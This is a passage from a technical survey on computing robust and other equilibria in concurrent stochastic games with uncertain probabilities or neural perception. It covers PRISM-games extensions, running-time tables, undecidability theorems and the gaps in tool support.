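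To find nature's worst choice, the program gives each possible next state its lower bound and then assigns the remaining probability, starting with the worst state. Suppose a joint action leads to three states with values 0, 0.5 and 1, and the bounds are 0.1–0.3, 0.2–0.4 and 0.4–0.6. The lower bounds add up to 0.7. Of the remaining 0.3, 0.2 goes to the worst state, which brings it to its upper bound, and 0.1 goes to the middle state. The probabilities are then 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and the expected value is 0.55, compared with 0.65 at the midpoints of the intervals.

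Intervals cannot express some kinds of partial knowledge, such as that one outcome is at least twice as likely as another. *Polytopal Stochastic Games* (Castro and D'Argenio, 2025) allows any linear constraints on the probabilities, but only for zero-sum turn-based games.

### The zero-sum case

For a zero-sum query, He and Parker turn the interval game into a larger game with exact probabilities. After each joint action, the larger game enters an extra state in which nature picks one of the allowed distributions. Nature only needs to consider the corners of the allowed set, of which there are finitely many. Player 1 wants the value to be high, and nature sides with player 2. Treating nature and player 2 as one coalition leaves a two-player game with the same value as the original.

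PRISM-games avoids building the extra states by computing nature's worst distribution for each joint action. It enters the resulting values in the table, which it solves with the usual linear program. In the medium access game with two slots and a hostile user 2, user 1's message gets through with probability (1 + *q*)/2, where *q* is the success probability of simultaneous transmissions. If *q* lies between 0.7 and 0.8, user 1 can guarantee a probability of 0.85.

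This guarantee covers only one side. Take a one-step game in which two players each choose A or B. Player 1 wins for certain if the choices differ, never wins if both choose B, and wins with probability *q*, again between 0.7 and 0.8, if both choose A. For *q* = 0.7, both players should choose A with probability 10/13, which gives player 1 a winning probability of 10/13, about 0.77. Player 1's strategy guarantees at least this for every *q* in the interval. But if *q* is really 0.8, player 1 can win against player 2's strategy with probability about 0.85 by always choosing A.

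### Equilibria that hold for every allowed probability

For players with separate objectives, He and Parker define a robust equilibrium as a profile that is an equilibrium whatever probabilities nature chooses. Let $P$ be one complete choice of probabilities and $u_i(\sigma,P)$ the expected payoff of player $i$ under the profile $\sigma$. The profile is a robust ε-equilibrium if, from every state,

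$$u_i(\sigma,P)\ \ge\ u_i(\sigma_{-i}[\sigma_i'],P)-\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every player } i,\text{ every strategy }\sigma_i'\text{ and every allowed } P.$$

An ε-robust equilibrium with ε = 0 is an exact robust equilibrium. A robust welfare-optimal equilibrium is the robust equilibrium with the largest total payoff when nature chooses the transition probabilities that minimize that total.

In the medium access game with one slot left, each user's best action is to transmit, whatever the value of *q*, so transmitting at once is a robust equilibrium. With two slots, taking turns is also a robust equilibrium, since neither user risks a collision. The value of *q* changes some payoffs in these games, but not which action is best.

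Other games have no robust equilibrium. In He and Parker's illustration, player 2 chooses between two actions that reach player 2's target with unknown probabilities *p* and *q*, both between 0.4 and 0.6, and player 1's choice makes no difference. For any fixed values, the game has an equilibrium in which player 2 picks the action with the higher probability. But the first action is the only best choice when *p* is larger, and the second when *q* is larger, so no strategy is best for all allowed values.

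If player 2 tosses a fair coin, the chance of success can be up to 0.1 lower than with the better action, and every other strategy can fall short by more. The game therefore has a robust ε-equilibrium only for ε ≥ 0.1, whereas games with exact probabilities have an ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0.

The definition is demanding because it requires that no player would want to change strategy even after learning the true probabilities. One could instead require each player to maximise their own worst-case payoff. This is easier to meet. In the illustration, every strategy of player 2 has the same worst case, 0.4, so every strategy would qualify. But it would not stop a player from deviating after learning from experience which action was better.

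Equilibria in mixed strategies are especially fragile because they depend on a player being exactly indifferent between several actions, and a small change in a probability usually removes that indifference. In the one-step game with A and B, the only equilibrium has both players choosing A with probability 1/(2 − *q*), which is different for every *q*, so there is no robust equilibrium. This contradicts He and Parker's statement that, in the zero-sum case, an equilibrium of the larger game is always a robust equilibrium. Their result about the value still holds, and so does player 1's guarantee.

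### Nature as a third player

When the players have separate objectives, nature has no obvious player to side with, so He and Parker model it as a third player that minimises the other two's total payoff. General three-player tables require nonlinear optimisation, but the ones here can be reduced to bimatrix games. The program computes nature's choice for each joint action in advance, ranking the next states by the sum of the two players' values, and then lists the equilibria of the remaining two-player table with the SMT method.

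Every robust equilibrium of the interval game corresponds to an equilibrium of the three-player game, but the reverse is not true. He and Parker show this with a one-shot game in which *p* lies between 0.2 and 0.4:

| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses A | 1, 1 | 0.2, 0.2 |
| Player 1 chooses B | 0.2, 0.7 | 2*p*, 1 − *p* |

If both choose B, the total is 1 + *p*, so nature picks *p* = 0.2 and the payoffs are (0.4, 0.8). Neither player gains by switching to A, which would give player 1 only 0.2 and player 2 only 0.7. But if *p* is 0.4, player 2 gets 0.6 from B and would gain by switching to A, which still gives 0.7. Both choosing B is therefore an equilibrium of the three-player game but not a robust one. Both choosing A is robust, because no uncertain probability affects its payoffs or those of any deviation from it.

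PRISM-games therefore has to filter the candidates. For each one, it fixes each player's strategy in turn and lets the other player deviate, now with the probabilities chosen to favor the deviator. This is a Markov decision process with intervals, and its optimal value is the most the deviator could get under any allowed probabilities. PRISM-games keeps the candidates in which neither player can gain more than ε by deviating, then picks the one with the highest worst-case total.

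### What the answer guarantees

If the true probabilities lie within the intervals, neither player can gain more than ε by deviating alone from a robust ε-equilibrium, and the total payoff is at least the worst-case total. The individual values listed for a welfare-optimal equilibrium are the payoffs under the probabilities that minimise the total, so one player may get less under other probabilities. For example, if the 0.7 in the table were 0.5, the profile in which both players choose B would be robust, with listed values (0.4, 0.8), but player 2 would get only 0.6 at *p* = 0.4.

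The result can also be too cautious, because the analysis covers some cases that cannot occur if the probabilities are fixed but unknown. Nature may choose different values in different states even if a single physical quantity, such as the strength of radio interference, determines them all. With a deadline, it may also change its choice over time. In one of He and Parker's examples, player 1 has two steps to reach a target, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5. A failed attempt leaves player 1 either in place or in a dead end. Nature makes the dead end as likely as possible when two steps are left, but its choice makes no difference when one step is left.

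The program stops if no candidate survives in some state, but the game may still have a robust equilibrium. The tables depend on which equilibrium the program chose in later states, and choosing a different one there, with a lower total, could have left a candidate in the earlier state. Choosing the best equilibrium separately in each state can also miss the best total for the whole game, as it can with exact probabilities.

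### Running times with intervals

He and Parker took models from the 2020 PRISM-games experiments and widened every probability other than 0 and 1 by 0.01 in each direction, or by 1/257 for Aloha. The table compares the times for equilibrium queries.

| Game | States | Exact probabilities | Intervals | Total, exact | Total, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, 8 × 8 grid, 8 steps | 3,970 | 1.0 s | 55 s | 0.92 | 0.84 |
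| Robots, 12 × 12 grid, 12 steps | 20,450 | 8.6 s | 2,896 s | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Medium access, energy for 10 transmissions | 10,591 | 578 s | 614 s | 26.10 | 25.88 |
| Medium access, energy for 15 transmissions | 33,886 | 1,148 s | 6,109 s | 34.35 | 34.06 |
| Power control | 32,812 | 16 s | 2,615 s | 13,357.80 | 13,354.41 |
| Aloha with a deadline | 413,035 | 4.0 s | 3,306 s | 1.97 | 1.97 |

Using intervals instead of exact probabilities increases the running time by anywhere from 6 percent to a factor of more than 800. In Aloha the players rarely have a choice, so solving the tables takes almost no time, and most of the added time probably goes into nature's choices and the filtering. In the smaller medium access game, solving the tables already takes so long that the extra work adds relatively little. The worst case in the extended results is a robot game on an 8 × 8 grid in which only one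 robot has a deadline. It took 18 seconds with exact probabilities and more than five hours with intervals.

For another robot query, in which both robots minimise their expected number of steps, the program found no robust equilibrium, even though the intervals extend only one percentage point in each direction. The lack of a robust equilibrium is therefore a practical problem as well as a theoretical one.

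Zero-sum queries took at most about twice as long with interval probabilities as with exact ones. For the largest Aloha game, with 2.2 million states, the interval computation was slightly faster, at 4,261 seconds instead of 4,670, because the values converged in fewer iterations.

Nature always lowers the value in these zero-sum tests, so it helps a player who is minimising. When robot 1 minimises its expected steps on the 12 × 12 grid, the value is 13.15 with exact probabilities and 12.84 with intervals. A worst case for robot 1 could not be below 13.15, since the exact probabilities are among nature's options. A cautious user would need nature to raise the value instead, which the algorithm supports by assigning the spare probability to the states with the highest values first. Running both settings gives a lower and an upper bound on the result.

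He and Parker presented the extension at a verification conference in April 2026 and published the code and case studies as a separate download. The extension handles two players or coalitions.

### Agents that see through a neural network

Intervals allow transition probabilities to be uncertain, but the model still needs a finite set of states. A car or an aircraft moves through a continuous space and may recognise its surroundings with a neural network. Yan, Santos, Norman, Parker and Kwiatkowska introduced the neuro-symbolic concurrent stochastic game to model such systems in *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2022).

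Kwiatkowska and colleagues' overview defines each agent as having a finite set of local states and a perception function. The environment has a continuous state, such as the positions and speeds of all vehicles. The perception function is a trained neural network that sorts what the agent observes into finitely many classes, called percepts. At each step, the agents update their percepts and choose actions at the same time. Their local states then change, possibly at random, and the environment moves to its next state. The network is used only for perception, and ordinary rules and strategies determine the actions.

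Because the network has finitely many possible outputs, it splits the continuous space into finitely many regions, one for each percept. For example, a network might receive the distance *d* to another car, compute the scores max(0, 10 − *d*) for "near" and max(0, *d* − 4) for "far", and report the class with the higher score. The scores are equal at *d* = 7, so the network splits the distances into two regions, below 7 and above 7. Real networks have more inputs and layers, and their regions can have complicated shapes.

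The regions alone do not make the game finite. Distances of 2 and 6.5 are both "near", but if the distance grows by 1, the first is still "near" and the second becomes "far". The 2022 zero-sum method therefore works on finite abstractions of the model, which rely on assumptions about the functions that describe the model. The players maximise or minimise a discounted reward over an infinite horizon.

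### Equilibria over a few steps

To compute equilibria, Yan and colleagues fix a starting state and a number of steps and build the tree of everything that can happen, instead of splitting up the space. Each agent has finitely many actions and each random choice finitely many outcomes, so the tree is finite even though the space is not. The program runs the network at every state in the tree to obtain the percepts. It doesn't need to analyse the inside of the network, so the method works for any kind of network. Earlier work by Akintunde and colleagues, which did not look for equilibria, encoded the network as constraints, and this limited the size of the problems it could solve.

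The number of steps is also fixed because it is undecidable whether such a game can reach a given state over an infinite horizon, even without randomness.

Once the tree exists, backward induction finds a subgame-perfect Nash or correlated equilibrium, and re-optimising single histories can then raise its total payoff. Yan and colleagues built a prototype from parts of PRISM-games 3.0 and the solver Gurobi. To keep the problem small, the prototype uses strategies that depend only on the current state and the time, and it groups states that do not affect the decisions.

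One of their two case studies is the parking game mentioned earlier, in which percepts give the exact positions, so it needs no real network. The game has 258 states for six steps and 386 for eight. In the correlated equilibrium that backward induction finds for six steps, the second vehicle goes to collect its bonus and has too little time left to park, and the total is −2.5. In the improved equilibrium, both vehicles park and the total is higher.

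The other case study uses real neural networks. Two aircraft approach each other, and each has a collision avoidance system that issues an advisory every second, such as "do not climb". Each system has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory. Each network has seven hidden layers of 45 nodes and takes four inputs: the difference in altitude, the two climb rates and the time until the aircraft are no longer separated horizontally. A pilot can either follow the advisory, using one of two accelerations, or ignore it and not accelerate. The model also tracks each pilot's trust in the system, which usually rises when the pilot complies and falls otherwise.

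| Uncertainty in trust, first and second aircraft | Seconds until separation is lost | States | Building the tree | Nash equilibrium | Correlated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 2 | 100 | 0.06 s | 0.1 s | 0.05 s |
| 0 and 0 | 3 | 836 | 0.6 s | 0.7 s | 0.3 s |
| 0 and 0 | 4 | 6,997 | 37 s | 8.0 s | 1.8 s |
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 4 | 36,639 | 1,497 s | 26.7 s | 5.8 s |

Solving these games is fast, but building the tree is slow. Each extra second multiplies the number of states by about eight, because the two pilots have three choices each, which gives nine combinations. At this rate, a starting time of ten seconds would need more than two billion states, and the model allows up to 40 seconds.

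If each aircraft aims to increase the vertical distance, equilibrium strategies reach a safe distance sooner than predicted by a zero-sum analysis, which treats the other aircraft as hostile. When the payoffs also include trust and fuel, the pilots follow every advisory if they have three seconds. With four seconds, they sometimes ignore one to save fuel and end up 199 feet apart vertically, below the 200-foot safety limit in that test.

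These strategies may depend on the exact state of the environment, not only on what the networks report. A misleading percept can therefore change which actions are available, but it cannot hide the other aircraft. *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (2023) belongs to a later line of work that drops this assumption. The newest paper in that line appears to be *HSVI-based Online Minimax Strategies for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2024), by the five researchers who introduced the original model. In its games, one player sees the environment only through a network and the other sees everything. The two players have opposite objectives, so the method computes worst-case strategies rather than equilibria between players with separate aims.

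## Game classes with partial or no tool support

In the table, "check" means testing whether a given profile is an equilibrium, and "exists" means finding an equilibrium or showing that none exists. "Property" means deciding whether a formula holds in some or all equilibria, and "best" means computing a welfare-optimal equilibrium.

| Game class | Gambit | PRALINE | EAGLE | EVE | MCMAS-SLK | PRISM-games |
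|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | exists; for two players also property and best, from the full list | exists, best (pure only) | check (yes-or-no goals) | exists, property, best (pure only, yes-or-no goals) | exists, property (pure only, yes-or-no goals) | best |
| Concurrent without chance | – | exists, best (pure only) | check | exists, property, best (pure only, yes-or-no goals) | exists, property (memoryless only) | best, if the game settles |
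| Turn-based stochastic | – | – | – | – | – | best, if the game settles |
| Concurrent stochastic | – | – | – | – | – | best, if the game settles |

EVE finds the best equilibrium only through repeated queries about how many players can win. PRISM-games accepts equilibrium queries for a turn-based game only if the user writes it as a concurrent game in which one player at a time has a choice. PRISM-games selects the best equilibrium in each state, which may not give the best equilibrium of the whole game.

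Only PRISM-games covers the two classes with chance, and it doesn't answer the "property" question for them. For example, a user cannot ask whether some equilibrium lets robot 1 arrive with probability at least 0.9. The obstacle to closing this gap is a theorem.

### Equilibria with given payoffs in games with chance

*The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Multiplayer Games* (Ummels and Wojtczak, 2011) studies turn-based stochastic games with yes-or-no goals. Every such game has an equilibrium in pure strategies with finite memory. But no algorithm can decide in general whether a game has an equilibrium in which one particular player wins with probability 1. This is true even for games with ten players whose payoffs depend only on the terminal state.

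The proof builds a game that simulates a two-counter machine, a program with two counters that it can increase by 1, decrease by 1 or test for zero. Such machines can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can decide in general whether one runs forever. In the game, player 0 updates the counters, player 1 chooses the instructions, and the other eight players are monitors.

1. A counter with value $i$ corresponds to the probability $1/2^i$. Player 0 produces it by going round a loop $i$ times, surviving each round with probability 1/2, before moving to a marked state.
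2. At every step of the machine, the game goes to a final check of each counter with probability 1/4, and continues with probability 1/2.
3. Two monitors watch each counter, and their chances of winning always add up to 1/2. One can quit for a payoff of 1/3 and the other for 1/6. Neither quits only if their chances are exactly 1/3 and 1/6. If either does, player 0 loses.
4. Let $c$ be the probability for a counter before an increase and $c'$ the probability after it. The first monitor wins during this step or the next with probability $1/4-c/16+c'/8$. Later steps contribute another 1/12, so the total is 1/3 only if $c'=c/2$, which is what adding 1 to $i$ requires.

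The monitors' self-interest therefore forces player 0 to do the arithmetic correctly. Player 0 can win with certainty in an equilibrium exactly when the machine runs forever. (Separate monitors for odd and even steps bring their number to eight.)

The simulated machine may run forever, but the game ends with probability 1. Henzinger and Thejaswini (2026) point out in *Algorithms for Equilibria in Concurrent Stopping Games* that the problem is therefore undecidable even for games with this property, so PRISM-games' settling condition does not make it decidable. The theorem does not cover two-player games.

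Ummels and Wojtczak also show how the answer changes with the strategies that players may use:

| Strategies | Is there an equilibrium with payoffs in a given range? |
|---|---|
| Any | Undecidable, from 10 players |
| Any pure strategies | Undecidable, from 9 players |
| Finite memory of any size | Undecidable, from 14 players (13 if pure) |
| Memoryless, possibly randomised | NP-hard and in PSPACE |
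| Memoryless and pure | NP-complete |

A fixed limit on memory size also makes the problem decidable. It is decidable for arbitrary strategies too if every player must either win with probability 1 or lose with probability 1.

For memoryless strategies, the equilibrium conditions can be written as a formula over real numbers, with the players' probabilities as unknowns. A tool could pass this formula to an SMT solver, so the missing tool support is an engineering problem. *ε-Stationary Nash Equilibria in Multi-player Stochastic Graph Games* (2025) studies the approximate version for any number of players.

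However, restricting players to memoryless strategies can remove good equilibria. In one of Ummels and Wojtczak's examples, player 0 wins only by threatening two other players, and the right punishment depends on which of them deviated. Without memory, player 0 cannot tell which one did, so no memoryless equilibrium gives player 0 any chance of winning.

### Mixed strategies in games without chance

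A theorem by Bouyer and colleagues limits any extension of PRALINE and EVE to mixed equilibria. It shows that no algorithm can decide, for three-player games with payoffs of 0 or 1, whether some mixed equilibrium gives player 0 a payoff of 1.

Their proof also shows that no algorithm can decide in general whether a game has an equilibrium with at least a given total payoff. In a version with larger payoffs, player 0 gets at most 1, and the payoffs of players 1 and 2 add up to 8. The total therefore reaches 9 only if player 0 gets 1, so no algorithm can decide whether an equilibrium with a total of at least 9 exists.

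If payoffs can be negative, even the existence of an equilibrium is undecidable for three players. The proof uses the hide-or-run game, in which a runner hiding behind a wall wants to cross a road and a shooter has a single snowball. In each round, the runner hides or runs, and the shooter waits or throws. The runner gets −1 if hit, and 1 after crossing safely or after the shooter wastes the snowball. The shooter gets the opposite payoff, and both get 0 if the game goes on forever.

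The runner can guarantee at least $1-2ε$ by running with a small probability ε in every round, but no strategy guarantees 1. The game therefore has no equilibrium, for the same reason that the medium access game without a deadline has none when user 2 only wants to stop user 1's message. Bouyer and colleagues let player 0 choose between playing the original game and playing this one as the runner. The combined game has an equilibrium only if the original has one in which player 0 gets 1.

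The argument does not carry over to two players who each maximise the probability of reaching a target. Hide-or-run still has an equilibrium after 1 is added to its payoffs, although researchers had believed that this change gave a counterexample with non-negative payoffs. An endless game still pays 0, so a shooter who throws immediately at a hiding runner gets 0 and gains nothing by waiting, which makes that profile an equilibrium. *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (Rajasekaran and Vardi, 2026) still lists the existence question for two players with reachability objectives as open.

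One way around these results is to change the definition of an equilibrium. *Stochastic Equilibria under Imprecise Deviations in Terminal-Reward Concurrent Games* (Bouyer, Markey and Stan, 2016) counts a deviation as profitable only if all strategies within a distance ε of it are profitable too. In hide-or-run, it is then an equilibrium for the runner to run with probability ε and the shooter to throw. The runner would gain by never running, but this gain disappears if the runner instead runs with probability ε. Such equilibria always exist, and the paper gives an algorithm that needs only polynomial memory. None of the six tools implements it.

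### Games that may never settle

PRISM-games' settling condition excludes some games whose equilibria are easy to find. One is the earlier game in which two players take turns to stop or pass, and the one who stops gets 1/4 while the other gets 3/4. Player 1 always passing and player 2 always stopping is an equilibrium, since player 2 would get nothing by passing forever.

Tools for these games still need an algorithm that does not depend on value iteration. Bouyer and colleagues cite a proof that memoryless ε-equilibria always exist in concurrent games with payoffs at terminal states, so a tool could search for them directly. In general, it could not find the best equilibrium this way, and an exact equilibrium may not exist.

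### Long-run averages and discounted rewards

A player may have a long-run average objective, such as a high rate of delivered messages over unlimited time. PRISM-games supports such objectives only in zero-sum queries for turn-based games. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Limit-Average Games* (2011), also by Ummels and Wojtczak, shows that in concurrent games without chance, finding equilibria with given payoffs is decidable for pure strategies and undecidable for mixed strategies. A tool could therefore support the pure-strategy case, which only needs to be implemented.

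The undecidability is unsurprising because games with payoffs at terminal states are a special case. A player who stays in a terminal state forever receives that state's payoff on average. Brice notes that careful changes to the proofs extend undecidability to subgame-perfect equilibria.

Discounting is less of an obstacle, because a modeller can encode it in PRISM-games. A discount factor of 0.9 multiplies the value of a reward $t$ steps away by $0.9^t$, which is also the probability of reaching that step if the game ends with probability 0.1 after each step. The modeller can add this random ending to the model and ask for the expected total reward until the game ends. The game then ends with probability 1, although value iteration may still oscillate. The encoding works only if all players have the same discount factor. Built-in support would be convenient, and no theorem rules out computing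 approximate equilibria.

### Temporal-logic goals under chance

EVE handles any LTL goal but not chance, which PRISM-games handles only for simple goals. Ummels and Wojtczak's existence proof suggests how a tool could handle both at once in turn-based games. The tool would first turn every goal into a parity condition, as EVE does, and then compute, for each player, a strategy that is optimal after every history against all the others combined. If everybody follows these strategies, no player ever expects less than they could guarantee alone. Adding a threat to punish any player who deviates makes this strategy profile an equilibrium.

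This method finds an equilibrium, but its payoffs may be low. In a turn-based version of the file-sharing game, neither peer can guarantee a single download, so a profile in which both peers only download passes the test. Requiring higher payoffs makes the problem undecidable again, except where each player must win or lose with certainty. For that case, Ummels and Wojtczak give an algorithm that runs in polynomial time if the number of priorities is bounded.

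The exception is useful in practice. For example, if each attempted download succeeds with probability 0.9, two peers who take turns still succeed infinitely often with probability 1, so a tool could answer EVE's question about this game within the decidable case. The method can fail in concurrent games because optimal strategies may not exist, as in hide-or-run.

### Hidden information

All the stochastic models in the table assume that players know the current state. Without this assumption, the undecidability result already mentioned for EVE applies, even in games with no chance. Other undecidability proofs also need fewer players when players observe less. Bouyer, Markey and Stan report that the proof for concurrent games without chance needs 14 players if they see each other's actions, but only three if they see just the states.

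Games in which a player cannot distinguish certain positions become finite when the number of steps is fixed. Gambit accepts such games as trees and can solve short ones. But the trees grow quickly, and two players with two actions each produce more than a million possible plays in ten steps. A model checker that stored these games compactly and allowed each player a separate goal would go beyond the zero-sum methods for neural perception.

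### The best equilibrium over all histories

When the number of steps is fixed, solving Yan and colleagues' optimisation problem gives the best equilibrium of the whole game, but the problem's size makes it hard to solve. When the number of steps is unlimited, the theorems on given payoffs apply.

The problem becomes decidable again if approximate equilibria are allowed. Henzinger and Thejaswini found the first algorithm that does not restrict the players' strategies. It applies to concurrent stochastic games that always end, and decides whether there is an ε-equilibrium with payoffs in a given range. Its answer is guaranteed to be correct only if an exact equilibrium has payoffs in the range, or if no ε-equilibrium has payoffs in or near it.

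The algorithm describes each strategy profile by two values per player: the expected payoff and the most that the player could get by deviating. These values are enough to tell whether the profile is an ε-equilibrium. Starting from memoryless profiles, the algorithm computes backwards which combinations of values are possible if players can also use one step of history, then two, and so on. It rounds the combinations to a grid of small boxes so that there are only finitely many. Because the game always ends, history matters little after enough steps.

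The running time is exponential in the size of the game. For a game with two players, payoffs between −1 and 1, five non-terminal states and no transition probability below 1/2, the paper's formulas with ε = 0.01 give a history of about 1,055 steps and more than 10¹⁸ boxes per state. A practical tool would have to avoid examining most of them. The paper proves that the problem is PSPACE-hard, even for turn-based games, and reports no implementation.

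Henzinger and Thejaswini also consider players who judge a profile by the worst or best payoff that has positive probability, instead of by the average. For these players, finding an equilibrium with given payoffs is NP-complete in concurrent games that always end. This is much easier than with averages, but players who judge by the worst payoff treat a one-in-a-million failure the same as a certain one.

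### Checking a given profile

EAGLE checks strategy profiles only in games without chance. Rajasekaran and Vardi studied the same task for games with chance and a fixed number of steps, in which each player wants to reach a target. Each strategy is a finite-state machine that may randomise its actions. They found that checking whether a profile is a subgame-perfect equilibrium is in PSPACE, while checking whether it is a Nash equilibrium is EXPTIME-complete.

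A subgame-perfect equilibrium is easier to refute than a Nash equilibrium, although it is the stricter condition, since it must meet the Nash condition after every history and not just at the start. Suppose a player can either take a 0.9 chance of a prize or enter a maze, where ten correct turns in a row lead to the prize for certain. Under the player's strategy, they take the 0.9 chance, and would turn the wrong way everywhere in the maze.

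To show that this profile is not a Nash equilibrium, we must find a strategy that enters the maze and makes all ten turns correctly, because changing only the first decision gains nothing. To show that it is not subgame-perfect, we only need to look at the last turn, where a single change helps. In general, if a profile is not subgame-perfect, one small change is profitable after some history. An algorithm can guess this history and compare two probabilities using only polynomial memory.

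To check the Nash condition, the paper's algorithm solves a Markov decision process that can be exponentially large because it combines the states of all the players' machines with a step counter. The proof that no fundamentally better method exists holds even for turn-based games. In the proof, several players each store one cell of a computer's memory, and another player chooses between a fixed chance of winning and starting the simulated computation, which is the better choice only if the computation accepts. Checking a Nash equilibrium is therefore as hard, in the worst case, as computing a subgame-perfect equilibrium by backward induction.

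Building the missing tool is again an engineering problem, since the task EAGLE solves is also EXPTIME-complete. The PRISM-games case studies already include the main step, measuring ε, so a dedicated query would only need to accept user-supplied strategies.

### Leaders and followers

In a leader–follower or Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader commits to a strategy, and the follower picks a best response to it. Commitment can help the leader, as in this one-shot game:

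| | Follower chooses left | Follower chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader chooses up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader chooses down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Up is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so the only Nash equilibrium is up and left, with a payoff of 2 for the leader. If the leader commits to down, the follower chooses right and the leader gets 3. If the leader commits to playing each row with probability 1/2, the follower is indifferent between left and right, and the leader gets 3.5 if the follower chooses right. A strong Stackelberg equilibrium assumes that the follower breaks such ties in the leader's favour.

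Solving one linear program per follower action finds the leader's best commitment in a game with a single payoff table. None of the six tools has a dedicated query for this, although MCMAS-SLK users could express it for yes-or-no goals and memoryless strategies. Games over many steps are harder because the leader's best strategy may depend on the history of play.

Two prototypes work on such games. The algorithms in *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (2025) track all follower responses consistent with the leader's past decisions. They come within ε of the leader's best value and outperformed existing planners on five benchmarks, especially where the players' interests partly agree. In *A Stackelberg Game Approach for Signal Temporal Logic Control Synthesis* (2025), the players control a physical system and have goals in a temporal logic for continuous signals.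 The leader knows the follower's formula and plans around the likely response. This is more realistic than assuming a hostile follower, but the guarantee no longer holds if the leader is wrong about the follower's goal.

### Joint deviations

*The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory* (2024) lists several definitions that strengthen Nash equilibrium by also ruling out gains from joint deviations. In a $t$-strong equilibrium, no group of up to $t$ players can deviate in a way that benefits every member. In a $t$-resilient equilibrium, no such group can deviate in a way that benefits even one member, which matters for secret sharing and similar protocols.

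The channel with three users and two slots shows the difference. User 1 has a slot alone and succeeds with probability 0.95, while users 2 and 3 share the other slot and succeed with probability 0.75 each. If user 2 moves to user 1's slot, user 2 stays at 0.75 but user 3 rises to 0.95, so the equilibrium is not 2-resilient. If users 2 and 3 toss a coin to decide which of them moves, each has an expected success probability of 0.85, so the equilibrium is not 2-strong either.

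PRISM-games can merge users 2 and 3 into a coalition, but then it does not consider a joint deviation by users 1 and 2. Standard methods would suffice to test a finished profile for resilience. For each group and each of its members, one fixes the strategies of all players outside the group and computes the most that the group could obtain for that member. With five players and groups of two, this means solving 20 decision processes.

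A tool that searches for such an equilibrium may not find one, because some games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, have none. It would then need to report non-existence or, like the algorithm by Liu and colleagues, only limit the gains from joint deviations.

### Learning from simulated play

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains strategies through repeated simulated play. It does not need a complete list of states, so it can handle games far too large for the tools in the table. Its guarantees are weaker, because training a new opponent against the learned strategies can reveal a profitable deviation but cannot rule one out. PRISM-games can compute the largest possible gain from deviating because it has the complete model.

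In their work on learning, He and Parker try to get a guarantee from samples. Their algorithm for two-player concurrent stochastic games is given the states, rewards and possible transitions, but not the transition probabilities. During training, a central program controls both players and steers them towards rarely reached situations. Training stops when the estimates are accurate enough to solve the game for all transition probabilities that still fit the data.

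With a chosen high probability, the algorithm either returns an ε-equilibrium, whose total is within ε of that of the best exact memoryless equilibrium if there is one, or reports that no exact memoryless equilibrium exists. This report may be wrong if the solver that the algorithm calls overlooks a robust equilibrium, as the state-by-state method for intervals can.

The number of sample runs grows in proportion to

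$$\frac{R_{\max}^2\,H^4\,|S|^2\,|A|}{p_{\text{reach}}\;\varepsilon^2}$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $H$ the number of steps, $|S|$ the number of states and $|A|$ the number of joint actions. The smallest probability of reaching any relevant situation is $p_{\text{reach}}$. With five states, four joint actions, three steps, rewards up to 1, $p_{\text{reach}}=1/2$ and ε = 0.05, the formula gives about 6.5 million runs. Doubling the number of steps multiplies this by 16.

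The algorithm therefore works without known probabilities, but it does not handle larger games. It must visit every relevant combination of state and joint action many times and then solve the whole game, the step that already limits PRISM-games.
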